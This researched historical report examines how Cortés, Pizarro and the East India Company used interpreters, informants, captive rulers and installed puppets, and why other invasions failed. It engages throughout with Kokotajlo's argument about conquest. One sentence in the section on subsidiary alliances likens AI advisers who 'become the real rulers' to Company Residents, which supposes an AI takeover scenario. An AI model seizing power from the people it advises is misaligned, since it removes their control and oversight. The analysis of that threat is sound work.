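Cortés tried to gather some intelligence of his own. In late September 1519 he sent Alvarado and Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia ahead with gifts for Moctezuma and orders to scout the road. Bautista y Lugo (2019), in *Morir de mala muerte*, describes them at the top of Popocatépetl, looking out over the valleys beyond the volcanoes. But they spoke no Nahuatl, so they could not find out what the Cholulans were planning.

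### Felipillo and the Andean interpreters

Pizarro began training interpreters several years before he invaded. In 1528 he acquired two boys on the northern coast of Peru and took them to Spain the next year to learn Spanish, according to Coggle's *7 Myths of the Spanish Conquest 2*, a reader's notes on Restall's book. The Spaniards called them Felipillo and Martinillo. Plötz (2016), in *El intérprete Felipillo entre incas y conquistadores*, finds that the Spaniards recruited boys systematically from their first voyages south. The chronicler Pedro Cieza de León wrote that coastal people handed them over, and Guaman Poma wrote that the Spaniards stole Felipillo.

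The boys came from the edge of the Inca Empire, and Plötz thinks this must have influenced their attitude to the Inca rulers. They had also lived with the Spaniards for years by the time they met Atahualpa.

Later writers blamed Felipillo for some of what went wrong at Cajamarca. Just before the ambush, the friar Vicente de Valverde preached to Atahualpa through an interpreter, who was Felipillo in most accounts, and showed him a religious book. Atahualpa rejected the book, and the Spaniards attacked. Garcilaso de la Vega claimed that Felipillo had explained the Trinity as a sum, with three gods and one god making four. But Garcilaso was born after the ambush, in 1539, and he admitted that Quechua, the Incas' language, had no suitable words for the idea. Most chroniclers thought the interpreters generally made themselves understood. A better translation would probably not have saved Atahualpa,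 since Pizarro's men were already hidden around the square.

More seriously, some chroniclers wrote that Felipillo helped the Spaniards who wanted Atahualpa dead by exaggerating the strength and hostility of the Inca armies. Betanzos described him arranging a site near Cajamarca to look as if a large army had just camped there. Guaman Poma wrote that Felipillo deliberately misinformed Pizarro because he loved one of Atahualpa's wives.

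The people who told these stories had reasons to blame Felipillo. Betanzos had heard Atahualpa's side of events from his own wife. Betanzos and Cieza also prided themselves on understanding the Andes, and Plötz sees them as partly competing with the interpreters. A lying interpreter was a convenient excuse for the Spaniards who had wanted the execution. Ríos Castaño, in *Fictionalising interpreters*, finds that fiction and popular culture have since turned interpreters like Felipillo into symbols of betrayal. Still, Felipillo would have known that the Spaniards had few ways to check reports of a distant army.

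Pizarro didn't believe everything his interpreters told him. On the island of Puná in 1532, they warned him that the local lord planned to wreck the rafts carrying the Spaniards to the mainland. According to Cieza, he called them fuss-makers. Pizarro then used the hostility between two native groups there to make them fight each other, and killed the survivors.

Martinillo became don Martín Pizarro and received a grant of native labour, though Pizarro had cheated him of his share of the Cajamarca treasure. Felipillo went to Chile with Diego de Almagro, who executed him, according to Betanzos and another chronicler, for trying to start a revolt among the expedition's native people. If the chroniclers are right, an interpreter whom the Spaniards had trained for years had turned against them.

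### What Moctezuma and Atahualpa knew

Moctezuma probably knew more about the Spaniards in 1519 than they knew about him. Díaz describes an official who met Cortés on the coast and had painters record the Spanish captains, soldiers, ships, horses, dogs and cannons, as well as Malintzin and Aguilar. The official took the pictures to Moctezuma. Moctezuma's ambassadors then travelled with the Spaniards and were still with them at Cholula.

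This system still worked while Moctezuma was a prisoner. When Narváez landed in 1520, Díaz writes, Moctezuma heard of it before Cortés did. He exchanged secret messages with Narváez, who told him that Cortés was an outlaw. Moctezuma only later showed Cortés a cloth with the new ships painted on it.

The Inca court also had spies. Diego de Trujillo, who was with the Spaniards, describes an Inca who had visited their camp disguised as a coastal villager. Hernando Pizarro had hit him on the head without realising who he was. The day before the ambush, the man recognised Hernando outside Atahualpa's quarters and went in to say so. Atahualpa demanded that the Spaniards return everything they had taken from his subjects and leave, so he also knew what they had been doing on the coast.

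Moctezuma and Atahualpa both received reports about the Spaniards, but the Mexica could not learn from a painting of a horse how to stop a cavalry charge, and Atahualpa could not learn from a count of Pizarro's men that they planned a kidnapping. People who had grown up in the region explained its politics to the Spaniards. Atahualpa had no Spaniard to explain the invaders to him, and Moctezuma was already a prisoner when he first heard from Narváez.

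Some of the Maya did have such a person. Gonzalo Guerrero, a sailor who survived the same shipwreck as Aguilar, had married a Maya woman and refused to leave with Cortés. Spaniards later blamed him for teaching the Maya how to fight them. Nobody can say how much he contributed, but he may be one more reason Yucatán took so long to conquer.

### The Company's newswriters and spies

The East India Company had good knowledge of Bengal before it fought there, but it knew little about most of India until much later. Bayly (1997), in *Political intelligence and indigenous informants during the conquest of India*, judges that even in 1785 the British were poorly informed about nearly everywhere beyond Bengal, Benares and their coastal bases. In the wars of 1778–83, Maratha and Mysore cavalry caught British armies badly unprepared. By 1808 the Maratha ruler Jaswant Rao Holkar had remarked that the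 invaders habitually collected news from every quarter.

The Company got this news mostly by taking over systems that Indian states had built. Rulers employed newswriters to report on events, runners called harkaras who carried messages and spied, and secretaries called munshis who drafted letters in elegant Persian, the language of diplomacy. The British took all three into their own service but never grasped the subtleties of the Persian style, according to Roque (2016), who reviewed Bayly's *Empire and Information*, the book that contains this chapter.

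The Company could also disrupt its rivals' sources of news. *The Paradoxes of Ethnographic Intelligence* reports that the Company bribed or threatened the provincial newswriters into silence, so the Mughal court received less and less news.

The Company's Residents, its representatives at Indian courts, depended heavily on their munshis. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* (2019) gives an example from 1799, just before the last war with Tipu Sultan. The munshi of one Resident, William Palmer, learned from a friend in a rival power's service that two Maratha leaders, the peshwa and Sindhia, were plotting to attack Hyderabad and ally with Tipu.

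In *Misinformation and failure on the fringes of empire*, Bayly argues that this sort of warning to the Company, rather than a lack of patriotism or resistance, is why Indian powers never formed a general alliance against the British. Oak and Swamy attribute the failure to the rulers' distrust of one another. The two explanations fit together, because a warning gives the Company time to offer one member of a coalition a better deal, and a member who distrusts the others is more likely to accept.

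Bayly mainly tests his argument on places where the British could not tap local networks. In Nepal (1814–16) and Burma (1824–26) they faced what he calls an information famine, and both wars were slow and costly. The Record, a Nepali magazine, argues instead that the Company's intelligence work before and early in the Nepal war was extensive and very successful. *The Paradoxes of Ethnographic Intelligence* notes that British expansion stopped wherever a regime had no court intrigues to exploit. A divided court supplies both informers and allies, so it is hard to tell how much the information helped and how much the division did. The difficult terrain in Nepal and Burma is another possible reason the wars there were slow and costly.

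*Negotiating the Disinformation Order* (2023) finds that the Residents had less trouble collecting intelligence than knowing what to do with it. They worked out elaborate ways to spot forged letters, and they distrusted rumours but sometimes had to respond to them. Some also misrepresented their own activities to their superiors in Calcutta, so a governor-general could be misled by his own staff as well as by Indians.

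The British became less well informed in some ways as they grew more powerful. Bayly argues in *Knowing the country*, the conclusion to his book, that they lost much of their deeper social knowledge as British society in India became more hierarchical and government became routine. They had more statistics, but their contacts below the district office were weak. Indian rulers had also learned through marriage and shared worship, which were mostly closed to the British. Roque describes what Bayly calls "information panics", when officials who did not understand a district imagined conspiracies of religious fanatics or well-poisoners there.

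The British did not foresee the real conspiracy among the sepoys in 1857. In 1853 John Kaye, a historian of the Company, had written proudly of its "remarkable intelligence" about criminal gangs. *The information order, the Rebellion of 1857–9 and pacification* describes his bitterness at discovering that the British were fighting blind. Kaye thought news of British disasters spread among Indians almost as fast as electricity. According to *History of the Indian Mutiny*, an official in Calcutta wrote on May 25, two weeks after Delhi fell, that everything was quiet within six hundred miles of the city. Twelve days later the sepoys mutinied at Allahabad, well inside that distance.

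Roque credits the telegraph with the British survival, since it carried their messages without runners who might withhold them. On May 11, as the rebels were taking Delhi, operators there telegraphed a warning to Ambala, to the north. The news reached Lahore, in the Punjab, and two days later the British there disarmed their sepoys before they could rebel.

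## Captured and installed rulers

An invader who knows who gives the orders in a country can try to give his own orders through that person. He can hold the ruler captive or install a puppet, replace either one if he becomes a nuisance, and leave the officials to work as before. A few hundred soldiers who could never run the storehouses and courts themselves can govern this way for as long as the officials keep obeying.

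How much control a captor gains by holding a ruler depends on why the ruler's officials obey. Some obey out of habit or because they believe in his right to the throne, and others because they fear for his life or their own. People who dislike a captive ruler's orders can also choose another ruler.

### Moctezuma in Spanish hands

The traditional account of Moctezuma's capture comes mostly from Cortés. In a passage of his second letter, reprinted by the American Historical Association as *Cortes decides to imprison Moctezuma* (2004), he wrote that he decided to seize the emperor six days after entering Tenochtitlan. He feared that Moctezuma might turn on the Spaniards, who were "somewhat troublesome and difficult to please", and he thought the emperor's subjects would submit more easily if he held him. He used the killing of some Spaniards as a pretext, telling Moctezuma to stay in the Spanish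 quarters until he had cleared himself. Weeping nobles carried Moctezuma there on a litter. When people in the city began to stir, Moctezuma ordered them to keep still, and they did.

Cortés also claimed to have governed through Moctezuma. According to *Cortes forces Moctezuma to tell Mexicas to obey King of Spain*, another passage from the letter, Moctezuma arrested Cacama, the king of Texcoco, and Cortés gave the throne to one of Cacama's relatives. A few days later, Moctezuma told the lords of the neighbouring cities to obey the Spanish king and pay him their tribute, while a notary wrote it down.

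Cortés dated this letter October 30, 1520, four months after he had lost the city. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Restall rejects most of the story. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the same title, Restall argues that Moctezuma collected animals and unusual people, and that he drew the Spaniards to Tenochtitlan to add them to his collection and was never their prisoner or puppet.

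Even sympathetic readers find this claim hard to accept, and Martínez Baracs (2019) calls it extraordinary in *El gran encuentro*. She also describes Restall's better argument, which is about language. Nahua etiquette required a superior to humble himself before an inferior, so Cortés could report ordinary politeness as a surrender. Martínez Baracs adds that historians have never settled whether Cortés seized Moctezuma near the beginning or the end of the 235 days the Spaniards spent in the city.

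Grunberg (2022), in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, objects that Restall denies Moctezuma's captivity without citing sources, although many witnesses in the archives describe it. But Grunberg thinks the story that Moctezuma submitted to Cortés is very probably false. On the present evidence, the best guess is that Cortés held Moctezuma captive but Moctezuma never gave him the empire.

Moctezuma could not stop the uprising of 1520. According to Cortés's account in *Cortes learns of revolt in Tenochtitlan*, the garrison wrote to him on the coast after Alvarado's massacre. The Mexica were attacking from all sides, setting fires and digging mines, and the garrison thought only an order from Moctezuma could save it. After Cortés returned, Moctezuma went up to speak to the crowd, but the attacks continued. In most Spanish accounts, stones from the crowd wounded him and he died soon afterwards,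 while in some native accounts the Spaniards killed him. Restall believes the native accounts. Grunberg doubts them because, he argues, only Moctezuma could have got his captors out alive, but by then Moctezuma probably couldn't have done so.

The Mexica nobles elected their emperors and could replace Moctezuma while he was a captive. Cortés released Moctezuma's brother Cuitláhuac, reportedly so that he would reopen the market and the Spaniards could get food. Cuitláhuac instead led the attack on the Spaniards, and the nobles made him emperor.

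### The ambush at Cajamarca

Covey describes Cajamarca as the violent betrayal of a diplomatic meeting and thinks calling it a battle is a mistake. On November 15, 1532, Spanish horsemen visited Atahualpa's camp outside the town and offered to fight his enemies for him. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, which by Inca custom marked them as his subjects, and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day.

In his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo* (1533), Hernando Pizarro counted 60 horsemen and 90 foot soldiers on the Spanish side, slightly fewer than the usual figure of 168. The art historian Adam Herring reports in *Art and Vision in the Inca Empire* that the Spaniards estimated the Inca army at 40,000 or more. Twenty years later, Inca nobles remembered 87,000 fighting men.

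Hardly any of those fighting men were in the square. Atahualpa brought five or six thousand attendants, equal to about a seventh of the army at its lower estimate. By Hernando's account, they had no weapons except small darts and slings under their shirts. The Spaniards hid in the long buildings around the square and waited all day, some so frightened that they wet themselves. When the friar's interview with Atahualpa failed, they fired their few small cannons, and the horsemen charged into a crowd that could not get out.

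Atahualpa's bearers and the lords around him died trying to hold up his litter. Herring thinks nearly the whole retinue was killed, though an early Spanish estimate puts the dead at about 2,000. No Spaniard died, but Pizarro cut his hand on one of his own men's blades while stopping them from killing Atahualpa.

The armed troops outside the town did not fight that evening. Hernando thought this was because night had fallen, but darkness can't be the whole explanation. According to his letter, the Inca camp was still full of people the next morning, and the Spaniards told them to go home. Many came from distant provinces and had little reason to die for Atahualpa, and the lords who would have given them orders were dead. Kokotajlo suggests that they were confused by the new weapons and afraid of getting the emperor killed.

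### What the captive was worth

Atahualpa's own orders kept the other armies away. He offered to fill a room with gold up to a line above a man's reach, and another twice over with silver, and sent messengers across the empire to collect it. He also had his captive brother Huáscar killed so that Pizarro could not put Huáscar on the throne instead.

Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him in captivity. Three Spaniards travelled to Cuzco and back under his protection. Early in 1533 Hernando Pizarro took about two dozen men to find Chalcuchima, one of Atahualpa's best generals, who was at Jauja with a reported 35,000 soldiers. Hernando persuaded him to come to Cajamarca, where the Spaniards imprisoned him too.

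Covey stresses that Atahualpa was not the legitimate Inca, and that Pizarro knew this before he reached Cajamarca. But Herring points out that the claim that he was illegitimate came from Huáscar's supporters, who had lost the war to Atahualpa, and from Pizarro's friends, who wanted to excuse the killing of a king. Inca princes had taken the throne by force before. Chalcuchima and the other generals, who had won Atahualpa the empire, saw him as the rightful ruler, and nobody else could easily take his place once Huáscar was dead.

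This is the best example in the three conquests of a small force succeeding without local allies. In about half an hour, 168 men captured the most powerful man in the Andes and killed many of his lords. They then survived for eight months in the middle of his empire and collected, by the usual estimate, about six tonnes of gold and nearly twelve of silver. A horseman's share was 9,000 *castellanos*, about 41 kilograms of gold.

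The Spaniards still held only Cajamarca and a small settlement on the coast, and everything else they got came through Atahualpa. They had also needed him to let them reach Cajamarca. Hernando wrote that the Incas could very easily have stopped them in the mountain passes. Covey notes that the Spaniards saw the ambush as hostage-taking, a familiar practice in Europe, where Spanish troops had captured the king of France in 1525 and Pope Clement VII in 1527. Both men went free after making payments or concessions.

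Pedro Sancho, Pizarro's secretary, writes in *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* that Pizarro formally declared Atahualpa's ransom paid, then announced that he would keep Atahualpa prisoner until more Spaniards came. Sancho says Atahualpa was secretly summoning 50,000 men from Quito to attack the camp from five sides. The Spaniards tried Atahualpa and strangled him on July 26, 1533.

Covey finds little evidence of the plot. In some accounts Hernando de Soto, one of the captains, was away looking for the alleged army and found nothing. The better explanation for Atahualpa's execution is that he had become less useful. He had delivered the gold, and about 150 newly arrived Spaniards, who would get little of it, wanted to move on to Cuzco, where many people hated him. Atahualpa had a severe commitment problem, because he had no way to hold Pizarro to his promise to free him once the gold had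 arrived.

### Túpac Huallpa and Manco Inca

Pizarro immediately looked for another Inca. According to Sancho, Pizarro reasoned that the Andean lords were used to paying tribute to one ruler, and that without one, each would go his own way and the Spaniards would have to win them over separately. He chose Túpac Huallpa, another son of Huayna Capac. About fifty lords raised the Spanish royal standard in turn and promised to obey the emperor Charles V, then Pizarro, then the new Inca.

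Atahualpa's generals made no such promise. As the Spaniards marched south, they heard that warriors were gathering near Jauja. The new Inca knew nothing about it, according to Sancho, and the Spaniards stopped messengers from reaching him with the news. The new Inca died at Jauja that autumn. The Spaniards suspected Chalcuchima, one of Atahualpa's generals, of poisoning him and burned the general alive.

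Manco Inca was far more useful to Pizarro because he brought supporters of his own. He met Pizarro outside Cuzco in November 1533, when Atahualpa's general Quisquis still held the city and was hunting down Manco's family. The two men needed each other for a year or two. Pizarro gave Manco the throne, and Manco supplied thousands of warriors to help drive Quisquis north.

Once the northern army was gone, the Spaniards in Cuzco treated Manco as a source of gold. Pizarro's younger brothers chained him up after he tried to escape in 1535, and Gonzalo Pizarro took Manco's wife. Hernando, back from Spain, freed him. In April 1536 Manco asked permission to leave the city for a religious ceremony and promised to bring back a golden statue. Hernando let him go, and within weeks Manco was besieging Cuzco.

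Manco could raise that army partly because the Spaniards had crowned him with full Inca ceremony. They needed a ruler whom people would obey, and people kept obeying him after he left. The next year the Spaniards crowned his half-brother Paullu, who stayed loyal until he died in 1549. But his coronation gave the Andes two Incas, and people could choose which to follow.

### The nawabs the Company made

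Powerful people in Bengal already wanted a new nawab, so the East India Company did not have to kidnap anyone. The nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, had insulted and threatened the Jagat Seth bankers and passed over senior commanders. In the spring of 1757 William Watts, the Company's agent at the nawab's capital, negotiated with the bankers and with Mir Jafar. Omichund, a merchant and one of the go-betweens, demanded a large share in return for his silence. Clive had two versions of the treaty drawn up and showed Omichund the false one, which included his share.

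At Plassey, two other commanders joined Mir Jafar in holding back their troops. The troops who fought were mainly those of Mir Madan and Mohan Lal, perhaps 12,000 men, with about fifty French gunners. They outnumbered Clive's force about four to one, while the nawab's full army outnumbered it about sixteen to one. Rain soaked the nawab's gunpowder, a cannon shot killed Mir Madan, and the nawab fled. About twenty of the Company's men died. Clive did not know until late in the day whether Mir Jafar would keep his bargain, and at one point the Company's guns fired on Mir Jafar's men.

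Mir Jafar's son had Siraj ud-Daula killed, and Mir Jafar took the throne with a debt he could not pay. He had promised the Company, its forces and the inhabitants of Calcutta more than 22 million rupees, nearly as much as the annual revenue Clive later expected from Bengal. The treasury held much less than the plotters had thought. Clive personally received £234,000.

By 1760 Mir Jafar was behind with his payments and his own soldiers were unpaid. The Company's new governor, Henry Vansittart, forced him to hand power to his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who paid Vansittart and his colleagues about £200,000. Mir Qasim was an abler ruler, which brought him into conflict with the Company. He cleared most of the debts, moved his capital up the Ganges, away from Calcutta, and built an army. When Company men refused to pay tolls on their private trade, he abolished tolls for everyone so that Indian merchants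 could compete with them. In the war that followed, the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne. He died in 1765, and his teenage son had to accept a chief minister approved by the Company and keep only enough troops for ceremony and tax collection.

Each change of nawab also made the Company's officials richer. A parliamentary committee later counted about £2.2 million in presents from Bengal's rulers between 1757 and 1765. Officials who expected such presents were poor judges of whether Bengal needed a new nawab.

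### Subsidiary alliances after 1798

From 1798 Lord Wellesley turned what the Company had learned into a standard treaty, the subsidiary alliance. A prince kept his throne and title. In return he housed and paid for a force of Company troops, dealt with other states only through the Company, dismissed any other Europeans he employed, and accepted a Resident at his court. Hyderabad signed first, in September 1798, and agreed to pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for six battalions. In 1800 it gave up land instead of making the annual payment.

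Michael Fisher's *Indirect Rule in India* (1991) follows the Residents from 1764 to 1858. They began as diplomats and gradually came to supervise a prince's foreign relations and then, in many states, his ministers and his choice of heir. Fisher treats indirect rule as control that both sides recognise, over a state that remains sovereign in name.

The AI advisers Kokotajlo describes, who become the real rulers, look more like the East India Company's Residents at Indian courts than like Cortés. But princes listened to their Residents partly because the Company kept battalions nearby, at the princes' expense.

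The battalions also protected the prince from his own people. In 1817 Thomas Munro, a Company officer, complained that this made rulers lazy and cruel. He argued that Indians had usually got rid of a bad ruler by a palace coup or a rebellion, and that British troops now prevented both.

The system sometimes failed. In Awadh, the Company recognised Wazir Ali as nawab in 1797 and deposed him a few months later in favour of an uncle who agreed to pay more. Wazir Ali killed the former Resident at Benares in 1799. Baji Rao II, whom the Company had restored as peshwa, attacked the Residency at Poona in 1817 and lost his state. Neither man threatened the Company nearly as seriously as Manco had threatened the Spaniards.

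### When subjects obeyed

| Ruler | Time under the invader's control | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Moctezuma | Under 8 months | The Mexica ignored him and chose Cuitláhuac |
| Atahualpa | 8 months | The Spaniards killed him, and his generals fought on |
| Túpac Huallpa | Under 3 months | He died on the march |
| Manco Inca | About 2½ years | He escaped and raised an army |
| Mir Jafar, first reign | 3 years | The Company replaced him |
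| Mir Qasim | Under 3 years | He went to war with the Company |
| The Nizams of Hyderabad | 1798 to 1947 | The British left India |

Conquerors could rule through an installed client for years, compared with months for a captive. A captive's officials would send gold or stay where they were, because that required little of them and might save him. But they would not accept a massacre, and the Mexica revolted after one. A captive was also less useful if his people had a replacement. The Mexica had Cuitláhuac, while Atahualpa had ordered his only serious rival killed.

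The best modern evidence on installed rulers is Alexander Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2021), which covers foreign-imposed changes of government since 1816. Downes finds that these changes make civil war more likely, make the new leader more likely to lose power violently, and do not reduce conflict between the intervening state and the target. Overthrowing a government can break up its army and leave thousands of armed men with no employer. The new leader must also please his patron and his own people, who usually want different things.

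Invaders often choose countries that are already unstable, so some of the trouble would probably have happened anyway. Downes tries to correct for this, but no statistical method can do so completely. His cases are also later than most of the conquests in this report, and the outsiders in them often went home.

Still, his second mechanism describes Manco and Mir Qasim very well, and it resembles Robinson's point that a collaborator has two bargains to keep. His first mechanism has a parallel in central India, where soldiers the princes no longer employed joined the Pindaris, bands of mounted raiders, until the Company sent an army against the raiders in 1817.

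Hyderabad is an exception because its rulers feared the Marathas and so wanted the Company's troops from the start, and because after 1798 they had no independent army strong enough to use against the Company. Pizarro couldn't have done the same in 1533. He had no battalions to station in Cuzco, and he needed Manco's warriors because Quisquis was still fighting.

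## Invasions that failed, and whether allies were what they lacked

Cortés, Pizarro and the East India Company could capture or install rulers because they had got inside the countries they invaded. Many other invaders never got in, or got in but could not stay. When a listener at his 2020 talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had been lost. He added that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly starved too, that the Americas had no major empires besides the ones they conquered, and that some attempts to conquer India had probably failed.

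In the original post, Kokotajlo had been firmer. He denied cherry-picking his cases and wrote that "it's not like the conquistadors had many failed attempts and a few successes".

Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won. Someone who studies only winners may conclude that horses, steel and nerve win empires, but plenty of losers had them too. The historians' case for local allies has the same weakness. Allies, and divisions among the invaded, would predict little about who won if most of the losers had them too.

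### Three Spanish armies in the American Southeast

The lost expeditions in North America were not small. Three landed on the south-eastern coast between 1526 and 1539, and all their leaders had played some part in the conquest of Mexico or Peru.

Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, the judge who had reported smallpox in Mexico, landed about 600 people on the Atlantic coast in 1526. Fernández de Biedma, who heard the story from a survivor, wrote in his *Relation of the Conquest of Florida* that only 57 got away. The colonists lost a ship full of stores, and after Ayllón fell ill and died, some fought for command while others starved.

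Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, landed in Florida in April 1528. The best source is the *Account of Cabeza de Vaca* (translated 1905), by the expedition's treasurer. Cabeza de Vaca advised Narváez not to leave the ships, partly because they had no interpreter, but Narváez marched inland with 300 men. They were looking for the Apalachee, and in June they met a chief called Dulchanchellin, whose gestures suggested that he was an enemy of the Apalachee and would help to fight them. His people helped the Spaniards across a river and he sent them corn. Then somebody shot an arrow at a soldier fetching water, the villagers fled, and Narváez captured a few of them in an ambush to use as guides. The cooperation had lasted a few days, and it was the closest Narváez came to an alliance like the one Cortés had with the Tlaxcalans.

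The main Apalachee town turned out to have forty small houses. Narváez kept one of its chiefs as a hostage, and the Apalachee attacked the next day and kept attacking. More than forty Spaniards died of hunger and sickness, besides those killed by arrows. The rest made nails out of their stirrups and spurs, built five barges, and put to sea with 242 men. Four of the 300, including Cabeza de Vaca, got home after eight years.

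Hernando de Soto had better equipment and experience. He had been at the capture of Atahualpa and the assault on Cuzco, according to D'Elvas's *A Narrative of the Expedition of Hernando de Soto into Florida*. Fernández de Biedma, who went with him, counted 620 men and 223 horses at the landing in 1539, whereas Cortés had begun with 16 horses and Pizarro with 62.

De Soto also met people who wanted to use him against their enemies. Two chiefs in what is now Georgia offered him everything he needed if he was going to make war on their enemy, the Lady of Cofitachequi, and lent him 800 carriers. The Lady gave him pearls and half her town, so there was no war. West of the Mississippi, the people of Icasqui followed him against their rivals at Pacaha, and he gave their chief the plunder. Fernández de Biedma remembered the two chiefs later competing to sit at de Soto's right hand.

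None of this led to a lasting alliance. De Soto usually stayed a few days or weeks, seized people as guides and carriers, and moved on. He took the chief Taszaluza captive, much as Pizarro had taken Atahualpa, and Taszaluza led him to Mavila, a stockaded town whose houses were full of warriors. The Spaniards burned the town and, by Fernández de Biedma's account, killed almost everyone inside. But they lost more than twenty men and all their baggage, and 250 were wounded. That winter the Chicaza crept into the Spanish camp carrying fire in little pots and killed 57 horses and 13 or 14 men. Fernández de Biedma thought none of the Spaniards would have escaped if the attackers had followed up the raid.

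After de Soto died in 1542, a chief lent de Soto's successor a guide with orders to lead the Spaniards somewhere they would starve. They eventually built boats and fled down the Mississippi while warriors in canoes chased them. American Journeys, a collection of early travel accounts, puts the survivors at 300 out of 640. Across the three expeditions, about 1,500 people landed or marched inland, and roughly 360 survived.

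I doubt that de Soto failed mainly for lack of possible allies. American Heritage's *De Soto Ravages South* describes the region as a patchwork of "sometimes-warring chiefdoms", so he had rivalries to exploit. World History Encyclopedia's *Hernando de Soto's Expedition to La Florida* points instead to the absence of any "rich, glittering states to vanquish". Tlaxcala was such a valuable ally to Cortés because it could help him take Tenochtitlan, whereas de Soto's alliance with Icasqui won him some animal skins, shell beads and a little maize.

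That partly supports Kokotajlo's reply that there were no other empires to find. It also counts against his emphasis on experience, since de Soto was already a captain of horsemen when he went to Peru and saw an empire conquered there. Cortés did not repeat his success either. HistoryNet's *What made Hernando de Soto think he could conquer thousands of Indians* says he died deep in debt after paying for too many failed expeditions.

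### Three attempts on Yucatán

Yucatán is a better comparison, because the same family invaded the same people three times. Francisco de Montejo, who had served under Cortés, landed on the east coast in 1527 with up to 275 men and 50 horses, according to Sullivan's *Apoyo de indígenas foráneos en la conquista española de Yucatán* (2024). Hunger, disease and Maya attacks wore them down, and they left in 1529. On the second attempt, from 1530, the Spaniards founded a town in the ruins of Chichén Itzá, but the Maya besieged it until the Spaniards abandoned it. News of gold in Peru drew many of the men away, and by early 1535 no Spaniards remained on the peninsula.

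The third attempt worked. Montejo's son founded Mérida in 1542, and further campaigns subdued most of the peninsula. This time the Spaniards tried harder to recruit Maya allies, and got some. But they also had up to three times as many men as before, most of them experienced and hoping to settle. They protected their supply lines better, and Old World diseases had weakened the Maya. Any one of these changes might have been enough for the conquest to succeed.

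In a chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors*, the historian John Chuchiak argues that the Spaniards succeeded only because they brought large numbers of native soldiers and carriers from elsewhere, including Azcapotzalco, a Nahua town whose tribute the crown had granted to Montejo. Sullivan went back to the documents and found little support for this. Chuchiak's chapter gives figures for the people brought from Azcapotzalco that range from several hundred to several thousand, and no known document gives a number. But a royal order of 1550 does say that Montejo took many people from the town and that most of them died.

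Sullivan also doubts that Montejo would have hidden a large native army. In 1539 Montejo told the king about 1,500 native men he had raised in Honduras, because it made him look diligent. So a historian can't conclude that allies were present just because a Spanish letter doesn't mention them.

The evidence for Yucatán is generally thin. Sullivan (2022), in *La genealogía de algunas ficciones acerca de la conquista de Yucatán*, traces a well-known story about the capture of a rebel Maya priest to one old soldier's 1580 testimony. No other Spaniard is known to have mentioned it, and the soldier had left it out of his earlier testimony.

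### The Company's first war in India

The East India Company fought the Mughals seventy years before Plassey and lost badly. In 1686 its chairman in London, Josiah Child, sent ships and several hundred soldiers to Bengal to force better terms for its trade. After fighting at Hugli, the Company's men retreated down the river to a swampy island, where fever killed a large part of them. By the end of 1688 they had given up Bengal. On the west coast the Company seized Mughal ships, and in 1689 the emperor's admiral landed on Bombay and besieged the English in their fort for more than a year. The Company begged the emperor, Aurangzeb, for pardon and paid a fine, and in 1690 he let it trade again.

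Bengal had no one like Mir Jafar in those years. Its governor for most of the war, Shaista Khan, was the emperor's uncle, and no general or banker in the province had much reason to risk backing a foreign trading firm. Aurangzeb's enemies, above all the Marathas, were on the other side of India. By 1757 Bengal's ruler was nearly independent of the emperor and had rivals at his own court. But the Company also had more sepoys and money by then, which may have mattered as much as the conspirators.

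### Local forces that changed sides

Some invaders had plenty of local help but lost it mid-war. The Portuguese held the lowlands of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, with a few hundred of their own soldiers and thousands of lascarins, Sinhalese auxiliaries who served under Sinhalese officers. In 1594 they invaded Kandy, the kingdom in the mountains. During the invasion they suspected the commander of their Sinhalese troops of dealing with the enemy and killed him. Most of his men left, and the Kandyans destroyed the rest of the army.

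In August 1630 another Portuguese army marched into the hills. At Randeniwela several lascarin commanders went over to the Kandyans, as they had agreed beforehand, and nearly all the Portuguese died, including their captain-general, Constantino de Sá de Noronha.

The British later tried to conquer Kandy themselves. In 1803 they occupied the capital and installed a claimant whom hardly anyone supported. Fever ruined the garrison, many of its Malay soldiers joined the Kandyans, and the Kandyans killed most of the British soldiers after they surrendered. In 1815 the British returned with the support of leading Kandyan chiefs who had turned against their king, and took the kingdom almost without fighting.

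General Charles Leclerc had a much larger army when Napoleon sent him to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1802. He landed about 20,000 men to retake the colony from Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who governed it. By May Toussaint and his main generals had submitted, and the generals' black troops were fighting for France against the remaining rebels. Leclerc deported Toussaint. Then news came that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, and yellow fever was killing thousands of Leclerc's soldiers. In October the generals changed sides. Leclerc died of the fever a few weeks later, and Haiti declared independence on January 1, 1804.

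In Ethiopia, Italy had counted on the lords of Tigray, the northern province, to resent the emperor Menelik. The most powerful of them made peace with Menelik in 1894. Two others stayed on the Italian side until about two weeks before the battle of Adwa, then began raiding Italian supply lines. On March 1, 1896, the Italians attacked with fewer than 20,000 men, including several thousand Eritrean auxiliaries, against an Ethiopian army of about 100,000, many with modern rifles. Most of the auxiliaries stayed and fought, but the Italians suffered the worst defeat of any European army in the conquest of Africa.

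It is hard to say how far these defections caused the defeats. At Randeniwela they probably decided the battle. In Saint-Domingue the generals changed sides when disease was already killing the French army. They might have stayed with a healthy army, though fear of slavery would have been a good reason to leave anyway.

### Albuquerque, port by port

Albuquerque is a useful test because he attacked several ports within a few years, usually with about a thousand Portuguese. Kokotajlo calls local allies "crucial to his success", and adds in a comment on the talk that local troops helped to garrison the ports he took. But Kokotajlo overstates that success when he says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. The plan was to take the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean's trade, and that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea.

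The allies at Goa fit Kokotajlo's description. Goa belonged to the sultanate of Bijapur. Timoja, a Hindu sea captain from farther down the coast, told Albuquerque that its garrison was weak and joined him with his own men. The city surrendered early in 1510 with little resistance. Bijapur's army drove the Portuguese out in May, and they retook the city in November, when much of that army was away. At Malacca, in 1511, Chinese merchants who were on bad terms with the sultan lent Albuquerque ships to land his troops.

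At Aden, Albuquerque had several hundred soldiers from India, but nobody in or near the town took his side. The scaling ladders broke under his men's weight, and he withdrew.

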